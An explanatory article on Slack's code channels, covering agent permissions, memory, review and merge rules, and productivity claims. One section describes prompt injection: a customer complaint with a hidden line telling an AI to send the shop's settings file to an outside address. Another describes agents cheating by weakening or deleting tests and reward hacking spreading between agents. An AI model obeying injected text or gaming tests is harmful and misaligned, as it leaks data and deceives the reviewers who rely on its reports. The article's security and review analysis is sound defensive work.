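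Because of OpenAI's product names, a team looking for a coding agent could easily install the *ChatGPT Slack app* by mistake. That app lets someone search their Slack messages from ChatGPT and, if an administrator allows it, take small actions in Slack such as setting a reminder or uploading a file. It doesn't give the team a coding agent to mention in a channel.

### Have other agents joined since August?

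Steigman and Bowman promised at launch that more partners would join the original five, but none seems to have been named since. Slack opened its interfaces to custom agents in October, so a company may also have its own agent in code channels that isn't on any public list. Malte Ubl of Vercel said in the launch video that many Vercel customers were already building internal agents with Eve, the company's software for making them, and that code channels would give those agents more room.

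Slack also promotes Cursor as a coding agent that people can start from a Slack conversation, but that doesn't mean Cursor can open a code channel. Other apps can join a channel that a partner has opened. In Vercel's demonstration, for example, the app for Notion, a document service, joined the investigation.

### Choosing an agent

The table compares the agents as of December 2026. The entries for Claude and ChatGPT rely partly on how they work in threads.

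| Agent | How to call it | Where it works | What it hands over | Plan | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | @Claude | Temporary cloud sandbox | Draft pull request | Team or Enterprise | By usage, from a company balance |
| Devin | @Devin, or a watched channel | Cloud machine that keeps its state | Pull request, often with a video | No minimum named for code channels | Quota plus credits, or compute units |
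| GitHub Copilot | @GitHub | Cloud sandbox | Pull request | Copilot Business or Enterprise | Existing Copilot allowance |
| Vercel's agent | @Vercel | Sandbox, with previews on Vercel | Pull request with a live preview | Pro or Enterprise | On demand, some requests free |
| ChatGPT | @ChatGPT | Remote cloud computer | Unclear for code channels | Business or Enterprise | Unclear for code channels |

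Most companies' existing subscriptions will narrow their choice of agent. A team that already pays for Copilot Business can try code channels without a new contract once an administrator has changed the policy. A two-person company on individual Claude plans can't use Claude Tag and may find Devin or Vercel easier to start with.

Where the code is hosted matters almost as much. Vercel's agent makes sense for a site already hosted on Vercel but would be an odd choice for a phone app. Claude Tag and Copilot both work with GitHub repositories. Teams that use GitLab, a rival service, could look at Devin first, since Cognition has been adding GitLab support to Devin's automated tasks.

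Account requirements affect whether people outside engineering can ask for fixes. A support worker can mention Claude in a channel without a Claude account, but would need to link a GitHub account to start work with Copilot, or sign in to Vercel to use its agent. A company might find this barrier useful, or it might find that the people who notice the most bugs can't report them to the agent.

Vercel's preview and Devin's recordings give non-programmers the most information for judging visual changes. The preview is better for checking things the agent didn't check, because people can click around in it themselves.

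Cost is the hardest thing to compare because the makers measure usage differently and don't publish a typical price for a task in a code channel. Anthropic advises customers to run a pilot with a spending limit and watch what each channel costs. A pilot would work for the other agents too, provided the team gives each one similar bugs and counts the time engineers spend correcting the results.

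## What can an agent read and change, and whose permissions apply?

To fix the "Buy now" button, an agent has to read the complaints in Slack and change files in the shop's repository. Slack's settings control its access to the messages, and the company's settings on GitHub and with the agent's maker control its access to the code. The company can also limit who can instruct the agent.

Once someone adds Claude Tag to a channel, it can read and post there, and it can search the workspace's public channels by keyword. But it can't reach a system outside Slack until an owner of the company's Claude account connects that system, according to Anthropic.

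### What an agent can read in Slack

An agent may be able to reach every public channel, depending on how the company installed it, Jaime DeLanghe of Slack told Chain of Thought. DeLanghe also said the agent isn't "rooting around in random corners of your Slack", because a task starts from the conversation where it was requested. That starting point doesn't limit what the agent can read later.

Claude's search covers all public channels by default, including ones it hasn't been added to. An owner can limit the search to channels Claude belongs to, but Anthropic says most companies can leave the setting alone, since Claude might otherwise miss information the team expects it to have. The search never includes private channels. If a channel has a guest, such as a contractor with limited access to the workspace, Claude doesn't search at all, because its answer could reveal messages the guest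 can't open.

Messages in public code channels remain searchable after the job ends, which adds to what an agent can find. If an engineer pastes a customer's address into #bug-button-darkmode, Claude could presumably find it months later during an unrelated task. A private code channel avoids this, but Slack doesn't say which kind an agent must open when the request comes from a private conversation. If a complaint includes customer details, the person making the request should check who can see the new channel before anyone adds more details.

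Reading more doesn't always make an agent better informed. DeLanghe admitted that Slack is better at identifying what is recent than what is correct, though she thinks recent messages that many people have responded to are usually accurate. In the button example, the most active recent discussion might be about a color that the designers later rejected.

### What it can change in the code

Adding an agent to a Slack channel doesn't give it access to any code. For Claude, an owner grants repositories and tool connections in packages called access bundles. According to Anthropic, the owner can attach a bundle to a channel, a workspace or the whole organization, and each level inherits permissions from the one above. GitHub says Copilot's actions stay within the customer's existing GitHub permissions.

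Code channels may complicate this arrangement because each one is a new channel. Under Anthropic's rules, a new channel has no setting of its own and uses its workspace's. If an owner has granted access to the shop's repository only to the channel where support and engineering talk, the code channel that Claude opens from there may not have that access.

A similar problem could affect a company that tries Claude in a few channels and turns it off everywhere else. Claude stays silent in the other channels, even if someone invites it. Unless Anthropic makes an exception for code channels, Claude would be off in any code channel it opens. An owner can test this with a harmless request before the trial begins.

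### Who may give instructions

By default, anyone in a channel with Claude can ask it to do work. An owner can require people to have a Claude account in the company's organization and, on the Enterprise plan, a role that allows Claude Tag. When someone without the right role mentions Claude, it does nothing and the person sees a private notice. If that person replies in a thread that a permitted colleague started, Claude can read the reply as context but doesn't treat it as a request.

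If an owner turns on the role restriction, it may block fewer people than they expect, because every built-in role allows Claude Tag. Among people with company Claude accounts, it blocks only those whose custom role leaves Claude Tag out. Someone who belongs to two groups keeps access if either group's role allows it.

Claude is off by default in any channel that includes a guest. A company can let it answer there using only the access attached to that channel. Guests can then give Claude work but can't approve permission requests. They also can't stop the session, which is another exception to Salesforce's promise that anyone in a code channel can stop an agent.

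### A marketer asks for a new label

Suppose a marketer joins #bug-button-darkmode while the agent is changing the color. She has no access to the shop's repository, but she asks the agent to change the label from "Buy now" to "Buy today" for a sale. Whose permissions does the agent use?

With Claude Tag's default settings, the agent uses its own permissions. Claude works through the company's service accounts, so it can change the label and open a draft pull request even though the marketer can't open the file. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack*, a guide from the security company Tenable, compares this with the bots that many companies already use to publish software. Those bots also use shared credentials, no matter who triggers them.

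With Copilot, the marketer would have to link a GitHub account to start the job. But an engineer has already started it, and GitHub says anyone who joins from the original thread can add context or redirect the work. GitHub doesn't explain in its announcement whose permissions apply in that case. Vercel's agent prompts users to sign in and tries to open the pull request in the requester's name, so the agent depends partly on that person's account.

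Slack's staff give different accounts of what the marketer can do. Hernandez expects someone like her only to comment and advise. DeLanghe said that people who join a session get "authenticated into basically a development environment" and may suddenly be able to commit code, depending on how the agent's maker set it up. Both accounts can be true, because joining the channel doesn't give the marketer a GitHub account but may let her use an agent that has one.

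Asking for the new label is fairly safe, because the change remains a proposal until someone merges it. Requests for information are harder to control. If the marketer asks which discount codes the shop accepts, the agent could look them up in the repository and post the list in the channel before anyone reviews it.

### Should permissions follow the person, the agent or the room?

Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, calls permissions "a persistent challenge for anything multiplayer". He described three ways to assign them and said each has flaws, according to Okoone's *Slack code makes AI coding a team activity*. The article doesn't list the flaws, but the marketer's request shows several.

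An agent can use the permissions of **the person** who asks, for that task only. Claude Code worked much like this in Slack in December 2025. It chose among repositories already available to the user, according to PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code*. Under this approach, the marketer's request would fail, which is safe but works against Slack's aim of including people who don't write code.

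This approach also becomes confusing when several people share a session. If an engineer asks the agent to change the color and the marketer asks it to change the label, the agent needs a rule for combining their permissions. If it can do whatever either of them can do, the marketer gains the engineer's access. If it can do only what both can do, it can't fix the color once the marketer joins. The agent could keep the two requests separate, but the marketer would still see the diff it produced with the engineer's permissions.

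**The agent.** A company can instead give the agent one lasting set of permissions and decide who may call it. The marketer can then use all of the agent's access or none of it. Because the permissions belong to the agent, people can use it to do things they have no right to do themselves. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this danger "authorization laundering." Barring the marketer doesn't fully prevent it, since an engineer can still tell the agent to do what the marketer asked. That may be reasonable, provided the engineer has thought about the request.

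Permissions can also come from the channel where the agent is working. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* found that what Claude can do depends on the channel, so anyone there can use whatever credentials the company has attached to it. This suits a stable engineering channel whose members have similar access, but a code channel deliberately brings together people whose access differs. A colleague who invites the marketer to discuss wording also lets her use the repository, probably without thinking of the invitation as a security decision. If the code channel is public, she can join without an invitation.

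Claude Tag combines these approaches. It has its own accounts, what they can access can vary by channel, and a company can restrict who may call it. According to Anthropic, Claude can also use someone's personal connections to other services for a task in a channel, once that person allows it.

A task that begins in a one-to-one direct message and moves into a code channel would switch from the person's permissions to the company's. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* recommends direct messages for tools that should never be in a channel, such as email drafts or software licensed to only one person.

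Basing the agent's permissions on the channel seems workable if the company gives each code channel access to only the repositories it needs. The company should also assume that everyone in the channel can learn anything the agent can read.

### How much work is left for IT?

Salesforce says agents in code channels inherit Slack's permissions and administrative controls "without any additional IT lift", and that companies have no new infrastructure or identities to manage. This is broadly accurate for Slack itself. A private code channel is protected like any other private channel, so the company doesn't need separate rules for who can see it.

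An owner has to pair Claude with the Slack workspace and, if the company hasn't already, install Anthropic's GitHub app. Anthropic's setup page lets the owner skip the GitHub step, but then Claude would have no private code to work on. Claude's service accounts are also new identities, and someone has to provide one for each additional tool it uses.

Copilot also needs its own setup on GitHub and in Slack. Such setup is common for business software, but in a large company the people who run Slack may not be allowed to change GitHub or the agent's settings.

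Some of the work continues after setup. An owner can keep Claude out of channels whose names match a pattern, such as those containing "-confidential-". Anthropic warns companies with several linked workspaces not to rely on such a pattern alone unless certain conditions hold. A company with staff outside the countries Anthropic supports must require people to sign in, because Claude doesn't check where a Slack message comes from. If an owner withdraws a credential, a session already under way may keep it briefly. Claude Tag is still in public beta, so these settings may change.

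### What agents remember

DeLanghe said in September that Slack has no memory service for agents, so each maker decides what its agent remembers. Claude keeps notes about a channel, including facts that people ask it to remember and rules it writes to improve its work. Anthropic says Claude shares notes from public channels across the workspace and saves notes from a private channel in a separate store for that channel.

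In the button job, someone might tell Claude to use the darker purple on every button. In a public code channel, that note could affect another team's work on a site with different colors. In a private one, the note stays in the channel, so the next team to fix a button probably won't benefit from it.

According to Anthropic, owners can review these notes on an administration page, where only they can edit or delete them. But if a company lets Claude work with guests under channel-only access, Claude can also change the channel's notes during a conversation at the request of anyone it answers, including a guest, so a wrong note could come from someone who has never seen the code.

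Claude's notes on a channel remain stored after someone removes it from that channel in Slack, and they return if someone adds it back. To delete the notes, an owner has to remove the channel from Claude's settings, which also deletes Claude's sessions there and any web pages it published. Uninstalling the Slack app deletes Claude's data for the whole workspace.

DeLanghe said Slack was considering a memory that several agents could share. A team could then switch from Claude to Devin without explaining its preferences again, but a mistaken note from one agent could mislead the other.

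### Instructions hidden in messages and files

An agent's AI model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Someone can exploit this by hiding a command in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection.

For example, a customer could end a complaint about the "Buy now" button with a line telling any AI system to copy the shop's settings file to an outside address. Support pastes the complaint into Slack, an engineer asks the agent to investigate, and the agent reads the command along with the complaint. The command could also be in a GitHub issue, a code comment or a document in the repository.

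A company can't prevent this just by limiting who may give Claude instructions, because Claude can still use other people's posts as context. It can also reply to posts from apps and automated workflows that mention it, whatever restrictions the company has placed on people. A team whose support form copies customers' words into Slack should check whether a customer can start a job by typing "@Claude".

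The evidence so far is encouraging for Claude Tag. In July 2026, Pluto Security hid instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents, and Claude refused them all. The firm also confirmed that Claude couldn't connect to unapproved addresses using either typed commands or its web-fetching tool. But these were one firm's tests of one agent, and a differently worded attack might succeed.

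The blocked connections are more dependable than the refusals because they would stay blocked even if an attack fooled the model. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag*, a companion guide for administrators, treats everything the agent reads as untrusted and warns that written instructions to the agent aren't an enforced guardrail. A company that tells Claude never to share customer data should therefore also withhold access to any customer data Claude doesn't need.

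Anthropic keeps passwords and access keys out of the sandbox where Claude works. When Claude contacts an approved service, a separate layer, Agent Proxy, adds the credential as the request leaves the sandbox. A hidden command therefore can't make Claude reveal these credentials, but it might still make Claude misuse an approved connection, perhaps by copying private text into a pull request or posting it in a channel where too many people can see it.

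Slack's help page says that agents' responses in code channels are subject to Slack's acceptable use policy. The policy may help Slack deal with a badly behaved app, but it can't stop a reputable agent from reading a malicious message.

### Whose name goes on the pull request?

Pull requests from Claude and Copilot carry the name of the agent's app. An engineer who looked up the button's history a year later would therefore see from the author's name that Claude had changed the label, but not that a marketer had asked for it. The Cloud Security Alliance article says more generally that an agent's identity shows who acted, but not who authorized the action or whom the agent was acting for.

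The code channel can supply the missing names because it contains the request and the discussion. Nuñez describes an archived channel as a searchable audit trail. In the same report, Jeff Wang of Cognition says auditing is much easier when agents run in the cloud than on programmers' own computers.

An audit needs more than the Slack conversation, which shows what people and the agent posted but may leave out files the agent read or services it contacted. Anthropic records each change to Claude's memory and each network call made with the agent's credentials, and the connected services keep their own logs. Someone investigating a leak of the shop's discount codes might have to compare records from Slack, Anthropic and GitHub.

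Some of those records may outlast others. A company can set a period after which Anthropic deletes inactive Claude sessions, and an owner who removes a channel from Claude's settings also deletes that channel's sessions. The pull request stays on GitHub. A team can help later readers by asking the agent to name the requester in the pull request and link to the code channel. If the channel is private, the agent should also give the reason for the change, because some readers can't open the link.

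Even with a complete record, a company still has to decide who looks after the code. When DeLanghe mentioned the launch, someone immediately asked who owns the code if a product manager ships it. She told Chain of Thought that no single answer is correct for every company. The engineer who merges the new label should probably own it, because if "Buy today" turns out to be too long for the button on a phone, the marketer can't open the file to shorten it.

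## Can teammates catch an agent's mistakes before code ships?

Teammates can catch an agent's mistakes in a code channel if someone who understands the code reads the diff before the merge. Slack makes this review easier, but its documentation describes nothing that requires it. Whether a faulty change reaches customers depends mostly on the company's repository rules and on how carefully people review.

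At the launch, Steigman and Bowman presented Slack's argument that open work lets colleagues correct a wrong assumption early. That requires colleagues to speak up while the agent is still working. For the "Buy now" button, a support worker might see the agent testing the page in a laptop browser and mention that every complaint came from a phone. An engineer reading the diff later might never notice the problem, because a diff shows what the agent changed but not which devices it tried.

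In Slack's Halloween demonstration, the engineering lead, Chris, checked the agent's work and had it update the code before the presenters opened the test environment, according to GoTranscript. But he looked because a presenter had tagged him, not because he happened to be watching the channel.

Slack's partners don't seem to expect people to watch agents closely as they work. Malte Ubl of Vercel told the launch audience that he starts a task, waits for the agent to call him back, and has "zero expectation that I babysit it along the way". Jeff Wang of Cognition described a workplace where everyone runs dozens of agents at a time. People who work like that will see the finished diff, but they will usually miss when the agent made a wrong assumption.

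### More requests than reviewers

Nuñez raises the obvious objection that a company where anyone can use a coding agent may be overwhelmed by "AI slop", code that looks plausible but is poorly conceived. Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's product chief, happily told Chain of Thought that "people who have no business writing code" can now write it in Slack. Wang expects people without technical skills to push a lot of code into production and calls this a good thing.

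With a product backlog, someone normally decides whether a request is worth an engineer's time before anyone writes the code. Rob Seaman, Slack's interim chief executive, predicted "the end of product backlogs" at the launch, because a team can hand a bug to an agent as soon as someone notices it. The team can then end up deciding whether it wants a change only when an engineer is reviewing the finished pull request.

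Wang told Nuñez that the number of pull requests Cognition merges internally had risen tenfold in a few months, while its headcount had grown by about 40%. If everyone shared the reviewing equally, each person would have about seven times as many pull requests to check. Engineers have more time to review when agents write the code, but probably not seven times as much. Unless the pull requests have become much smaller, people must be reading each one faster or leaving part of the checking to software.

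The *AI Productivity Paradox* report (2025) from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found signs of the same strain on reviewers in data from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Heavy AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and a 91% increase in review time. The data can't establish that AI caused either change, and much of the AI use in 2025 was simpler than handing a whole task to an agent. Still, the results are what one would expect if code became much easier to write but not to review.

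Slack's executives respond that visibility cures slop rather than causing it. They are partly right, because some poor code comes from missing information, and a marketer's vague request may improve once a designer and a support worker join the conversation. But visibility doesn't give engineers more time, and each new code channel is another place where someone may ask for their time. Abdullahi (2026), writing for TechRepublic, similarly argues that making code visible doesn't make it good, and that agents could add noise to team conversations.

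DeLanghe warned on Chain of Thought that faster agents won't help a company whose code still has to pass 20 checks by 20 teams. She also said teams are still working out how to review code when a "coding agent factory" writes it all day.

### What if nobody looks closely?

In Salesforce's main example, a product manager spots a bug report and asks an agent to help design a fix. The agent opens a code channel, reads the conversation, screenshots and documents already shared, and proposes code. The product manager brings in an engineer, who checks the diff, runs the preview and tells the agent to open a pull request and merge it to production. Salesforce says this process requires no ticket, meeting or waiting.

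Salesforce doesn't say what the bug was. Suppose a customer has complained that the shop rejected a discount code at checkout.

The first possible mistake is in the complaint. The shop may have been right to reject the code because it had expired. Someone writing a ticket might have checked the date, but if the product manager doesn't, the agent starts work on a fault that doesn't exist.

The agent then reads the conversation and may find an old message saying that the discount is for everyone. If nobody corrects this, the agent could "fix" the checkout by removing the test for expired codes. A colleague from marketing could prevent that just by saying when the sale ended, and Slack's argument fits this kind of mistake best.

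The preview won't reveal the problem. When the product manager enters the discount code, the price drops and the fix appears to work. Everyone who repeats this test will get the same result, because they are testing only the reported case, not the underlying rule.

That leaves the engineer, who will see that the expiry test is gone and ask why if they read the diff. But the diff is short, the preview works and the product manager is happy, so the engineer may just glance at the change and approve it. Once it is merged, every expired discount code works again, and the company may not find out until someone looks at the month's sales.

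Salesforce's story includes several checks, but once the agent has written the code, only the engineer's reading of the diff is likely to catch this mistake. The engineer also approves the change before the agent opens a pull request. Many teams run automated tests when a pull request opens, so the engineer may be approving the change before seeing the results. It would be safer for the agent to open the pull request first and for the engineer to approve the merge afterward.

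### A sign-off is not a merge rule

An engineer approves the agent's work by writing "looks good" in the channel, or perhaps by clicking a button, and the agent goes on to the next step. Neither shows that the engineer has read the diff. A message also isn't tied to a particular version of the code. If the agent makes another change later, someone who joins the channel after that could easily think the "looks good" covers the new version.

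An administrator can set a stricter check with a repository rule on GitHub, which blocks a pull request from merging into the main code until, for example, one reviewer has approved it on GitHub. Messages in Slack don't override the rule, and it applies to both people and agents unless the administrator has allowed them to bypass it.

Slack and Salesforce promise a much stronger human check in some places than in others. Slack says on its product page that "Nothing ships without your sign-off". In its German announcement, Salesforce says a person must approve changes before they take effect. In its English announcement, Salesforce says that for high-stakes steps the agent prepares its work for an expert to sign off in the channel. Steigman and Bowman say only that such changes "can route to a person".

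On its help page, Slack says members of a code channel can approve an agent's work, but it describes no setting that blocks a merge until they do. Hernandez tells developers that approvals work within Slack, but doesn't describe a merge block either. None of the nine commands that Slack added for code channels is for approving or merging code. Slack therefore appears to rely on the agent to request approval and on the repository to require it.

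Okoone reports that administrators can stop employees outside engineering from shipping code until an engineer has reviewed it. The article doesn't specify whether administrators set this requirement in Slack, in the agent's settings or on GitHub. A GitHub repository rule would enforce it, and is the option a team can most easily verify.

This division of work is reasonable because the code isn't in Slack. But a company that takes the product page literally may assume it already has a safeguard that it still needs to set up. In a repository without rules, an agent with permission to merge could ship a change because someone who can't read code told it to.

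### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub lets repository administrators require an additional approval before anyone merges a pull request that carries the Copilot app's name, according to its announcement of the new Slack integration. If a repository already requires approvals, the person who gave the Copilot agent the task can't supply one, so someone else has to approve the pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

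In GitHub's own launch demonstration, Megan asked the agent to investigate the waiting-list bug and then merged the fix. If the repository had required an approval, hers wouldn't have counted. Mario Rodriguez could have approved it, but he had asked for half of the change, and GitHub's guidance doesn't cover a task that two people directed. Someone who hadn't requested any of the change would be a better reviewer.

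Some of GitHub's newer options reduce the human role in code review. On 27 August 2026, a week after Slack Code launched, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic code reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. A company has to turn on a policy and pay for the usage. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every Copilot review now includes Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready, and that an administrator can let Copilot's approval count toward the number the repository requires.

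The automated jobs that GitHub runs on Copilot's changes, called workflows, include tests but may also have access to passwords and other secrets, so a person normally has to click a button before they start. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this requirement, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

| Choice on GitHub | Unless an administrator changes it | What changes if they do |
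|---|---|---|
| Extra approval for Copilot's pull requests | GitHub doesn't ask for one | Nobody can merge until someone gives it |
| Copilot's approval counts | It doesn't count | Copilot can supply a required approval |
| Workflows start without a click | A person must start them | Test results arrive sooner, with more risk to secrets |

With the second setting on, Copilot could write a change and Copilot's reviewer could approve it. GitHub doesn't explain whether that approval would also count as the extra approval required for Copilot's pull requests. An administrator who wants a person to look at every change should leave Copilot's approvals off, or first test the two settings together on a harmless pull request.

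Copilot's approval does have one advantage over a sign-off in Slack. If someone later adds code to the pull request, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's, and the team has to ask for another review.

By default, the repository's own tests don't run until someone clicks a button on GitHub. This can mislead people who follow the work from Slack, where the agent may report that it checked its work even though those tests haven't run. Whoever signs off should open the pull request and see which tests passed.

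The extra approval is specific to Copilot, but a general rule requiring approvals also covers pull requests from Claude, Devin and Vercel's agent. Someone has to mark Claude's draft pull requests as ready before they can be merged, but that person doesn't have to read the code, so a team using Claude still needs the rule.

### What reviewers find in agents' code

Reviewers do reject and correct agents' work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with about 91% of similar pull requests written by people. Just under 55% of the accepted ones needed no further changes. The others needed revisions, often to fix bugs, improve documentation or follow the project's standards.

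These developers had chosen what to submit, and many had probably checked the code first. A product manager who can't read code couldn't do that check. The acceptance rate for requests like those in Salesforce's example should therefore be lower, though it might not be.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a much larger collection of about 456,000 pull requests from five agents, including Devin, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes tended to be simpler. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years.

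Acceptance rates are hard to interpret on their own. Maintainers may reject a pull request because the code is bad, because someone else fixed the bug first, or because a developer was only trying out an agent. A high rate can mean good code or careless reviewers. A team using code channels would learn more from the number of faults found after a merge.

The research group METR tested reviewers' judgment more directly in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench is a widely used test of coding agents that counts a fix as successful if it passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review nearly 300 agent-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. So experienced reviewers who read the code notice many problems that automated tests miss, including code that works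 but doesn't meet the project's standards.

METR's result supports Slack's claim that people can catch an agent's mistakes, but only for people who know the project well and have agreed to read the code. METR tested agents from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better.

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people. It found an average of 10.8 problems per pull request written with AI and 6.5 per pull request written by people. CodeRabbit used the automated code reviewer it sells to find the problems, so the figures don't show how many a person would have noticed.

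None of these studies involved a shared Slack channel. A company could run its own test by planting a few known faults in harmless changes, then comparing how many its engineers catch in a code channel and in an ordinary pull request.

### Do more people mean more checking?

More participation in code review seems to go with better software. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied three large open-source projects and estimated that parts of the software with little participation in review had up to five more defects after release. But participation here meant taking part in the review, and a teammate who joins #bug-button-darkmode without reading anything does not add to the checking.

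A crowd can also make each person less likely to act, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In an experiment reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening.

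Meta's engineers sometimes assigned a code review to a whole team, and researchers suspected that each member was waiting for another to take it, much as bystanders can in a medical emergency. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized trial with about 12,500 code authors in which the software also named one recommended person. Reviews then happened much sooner. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether a named reviewer finds more faults.

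A code channel can easily recreate the situation that Meta corrected. If seven people are in the channel when the agent posts a diff, each may assume that one of the other six has read it. Even if anyone can stop the agent, someone first has to notice a reason to stop it.

DeLanghe said that whether teammates catch mistakes depends on the company's culture. In a good session at Slack, she said, she relies on the lead engineer for code quality and security, while the designer and the product manager contribute what they know. In a company without good review habits, one person hands a colleague a massive pull request and tells them to figure it out. Relying on the lead engineer is a practical solution, provided the engineer knows that everyone else is doing so. A team can make that explicit by naming one person in the channel to read the diff and requiring that person's approval on GitHub.

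### When an agent cheats

Reviewers often rely on an agent's report that its tests passed. That report can be misleading if the agent has cheated, for example by weakening a test until faulty code passes. In the discount example, an agent could delete both the rule about expired codes and the test that checks it, and the remaining tests would pass.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports results from the security startup Gray Swan's own safety tests, which cover 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan didn't test Slack Code, and ordinary bug fixes may give an agent less reason to cheat than the test scenarios do. Still, a team that sends an agent hundreds of small jobs should expect it to cheat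 eventually. Reviewers should be suspicious of any diff that changes both code and its tests.

Adding a second agent to check the first may not help. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

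Vaid didn't test Slack Code either, but a code channel can hold several agents that read the same conversation. If Devin weakened a test without being stopped and the team then asked Claude to extend the fix, Claude could do the same. A correction from an engineer in the channel might not prevent this. It may be safer to give the second agent only the pull request, in a fresh session outside the channel.

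### Will anyone still approve the merge?

Wang told Nuñez that a person still approves every merge today, but that "maybe in the next year it's just going to go through automatically". He sells a coding agent and offered this as a suspicion, but the pressure he describes is real. If pull requests multiply much faster than reviewers, companies will look for some that can merge without review. DeLanghe also warned that keeping a person in every step of an automated process can produce "make work".

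GitHub already offers part of what this requires. An administrator can let Copilot's approval count for chosen files only, so a company could start with its documentation and keep a human reviewer for its payment code. Relying on Copilot's approval seems sensible for a spelling correction, but it is harder to decide about changes that look equally small, such as deleting one line from the rules for discounts.

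Automatic merging would make "Nothing ships without your sign-off" untrue, at least if sign-off means that someone has approved each change. It would also contradict Salesforce's promise that "a human is always in the loop". People would still decide which changes can skip review, watch for problems and reverse bad merges, but they would often be correcting mistakes that customers had already encountered.

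Slack's argument for visible work would also be weaker, because colleagues can catch a wrong assumption early only if they have time to see it. An agent that finishes and merges a small fix in ten minutes could archive the channel before the one person who knew about the expired discount code opens it. Companies that don't want this can already require a person to approve changes in the repository, whatever Slack's partners later automate.

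## Does working with agents in the open make teams faster or better?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between teams that use code channels and similar teams whose engineers use the same agents privately. Slack supports its case with an argument about open work, a few company figures and accounts from its partners. Independent studies cover related questions, such as whether coding agents speed up individual developers and what happens when two people share one AI assistant.

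### The claims behind "multiplayer"

Slack's argument contains several claims, and a team could benefit from some of them without the others.

Slack says that working in the open preserves the context an agent needs beyond the code, such as why the designers rejected a color. According to GoTranscript, Rob Seaman told the launch audience that when people use agents together in Slack, later agents and colleagues can use their conversations. On Chain of Thought, Jaime DeLanghe compared the archive to case law. She said an agent can recognize that a new incident resembles an old one partly because people talk about the two in similar ways.

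For this to help, people have to write their reasons down in Slack, and the agent has to find them. DeLanghe said in September that Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, runs several related searches and narrows the results, while outside agents had only a simpler search. Slack planned to give outside agents, which include the partners' agents in code channels, more of Slackbot's method later in the year.

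*SlackBench* (2026), an early test of this skill, uses Slack conversations in which people and coding agents worked on research projects, with each channel linked to real code. An agent has to search the conversations, summarize them and decline questions it can't answer. *SlackBench* first corrected false statements in the messages by checking them against the code. Messages in a real workspace haven't been corrected this way, so an agent can find the relevant conversation and learn something false from it.

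Slack also claims that colleagues correct an agent earlier when its work is visible. Even when someone speaks up in time, the correction has to save the team more work than it creates. If an agent will spend three hours rebuilding a checkout page on a wrong assumption, an early warning is valuable. If it needs five minutes to change the color of a button, the team loses little by waiting for the diff.

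Working in shared channels may also help people learn from each other's prompts. Mario Rodriguez of GitHub said at the launch that he can see what a colleague asks Copilot, notice that it worked well, and try it himself. DeLanghe expects people who use an agent for only one job to discover other uses by coming across colleagues' work in channels. This requires people to read channels they don't need to read, and the good result has to come from the prompt rather than the colleague's knowledge of the code. DeLanghe said some companies already hold "learning Fridays", where staff share clips of what they have done with AI. A team could get some of the same benefit that way without moving its daily work into shared channels.

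Cognition offers some support for the claim that more people can contribute. Jeff Wang told Nuñez that the company's sales team reports many of its bugs in Slack, and that someone technical then gets them fixed. Seaman replied that many such problems used to go unreported because nobody knew how quickly a fix could come. This is believable, but it helps the company only if the extra fixes are worth the engineers' time. A salesperson may know which fault is losing customers, or may pass on every complaint from one loud customer.

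Finally, Seaman says that code "is no longer the bottleneck", that a shortage of ideas, taste, judgment and craft now holds teams back, and that Slack Code lets everyone in a company's Slack supply them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people are qualified to judge different things. A marketer can judge whether an expired discount should still work, but perhaps only three engineers can judge whether a change to the checkout is safe. Seaman's claim holds for a team that lacks information from customers and colleagues, but not for one that lacks experienced reviewers.

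### "Over 70%" of code channels close within a day

In the launch post, Steigman and Bowman write that over 70% of code channels open and close within a single day, "from idea to merged PR". They also say engineers get unblocked sooner and work ships faster.

They don't say whose channels they counted, how many there were, or what dates the count covered. The figure appears in a passage about Slack's own engineers and came out on the day the product launched, so the channels presumably belonged to Slack and perhaps a few partners with early access.

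The size of the tasks matters even more. Just before the figure, Steigman and Bowman describe an engineer who uses code channels for bug reports and small interface changes. If most of the work in the channels was like that, a day was not especially fast. An agent could change two colors on the "Buy now" button in a few minutes, and the rest of the day would be spent waiting.

It's also unclear what "close" means. Slack takes a quiet channel out of the sidebar only after seven days, so a person or an agent must have ended any channel that closed within a day. But people also end tasks they have abandoned. Read literally, the sentence implies that all of these channels produced a merged pull request, though it more likely describes the typical channel.

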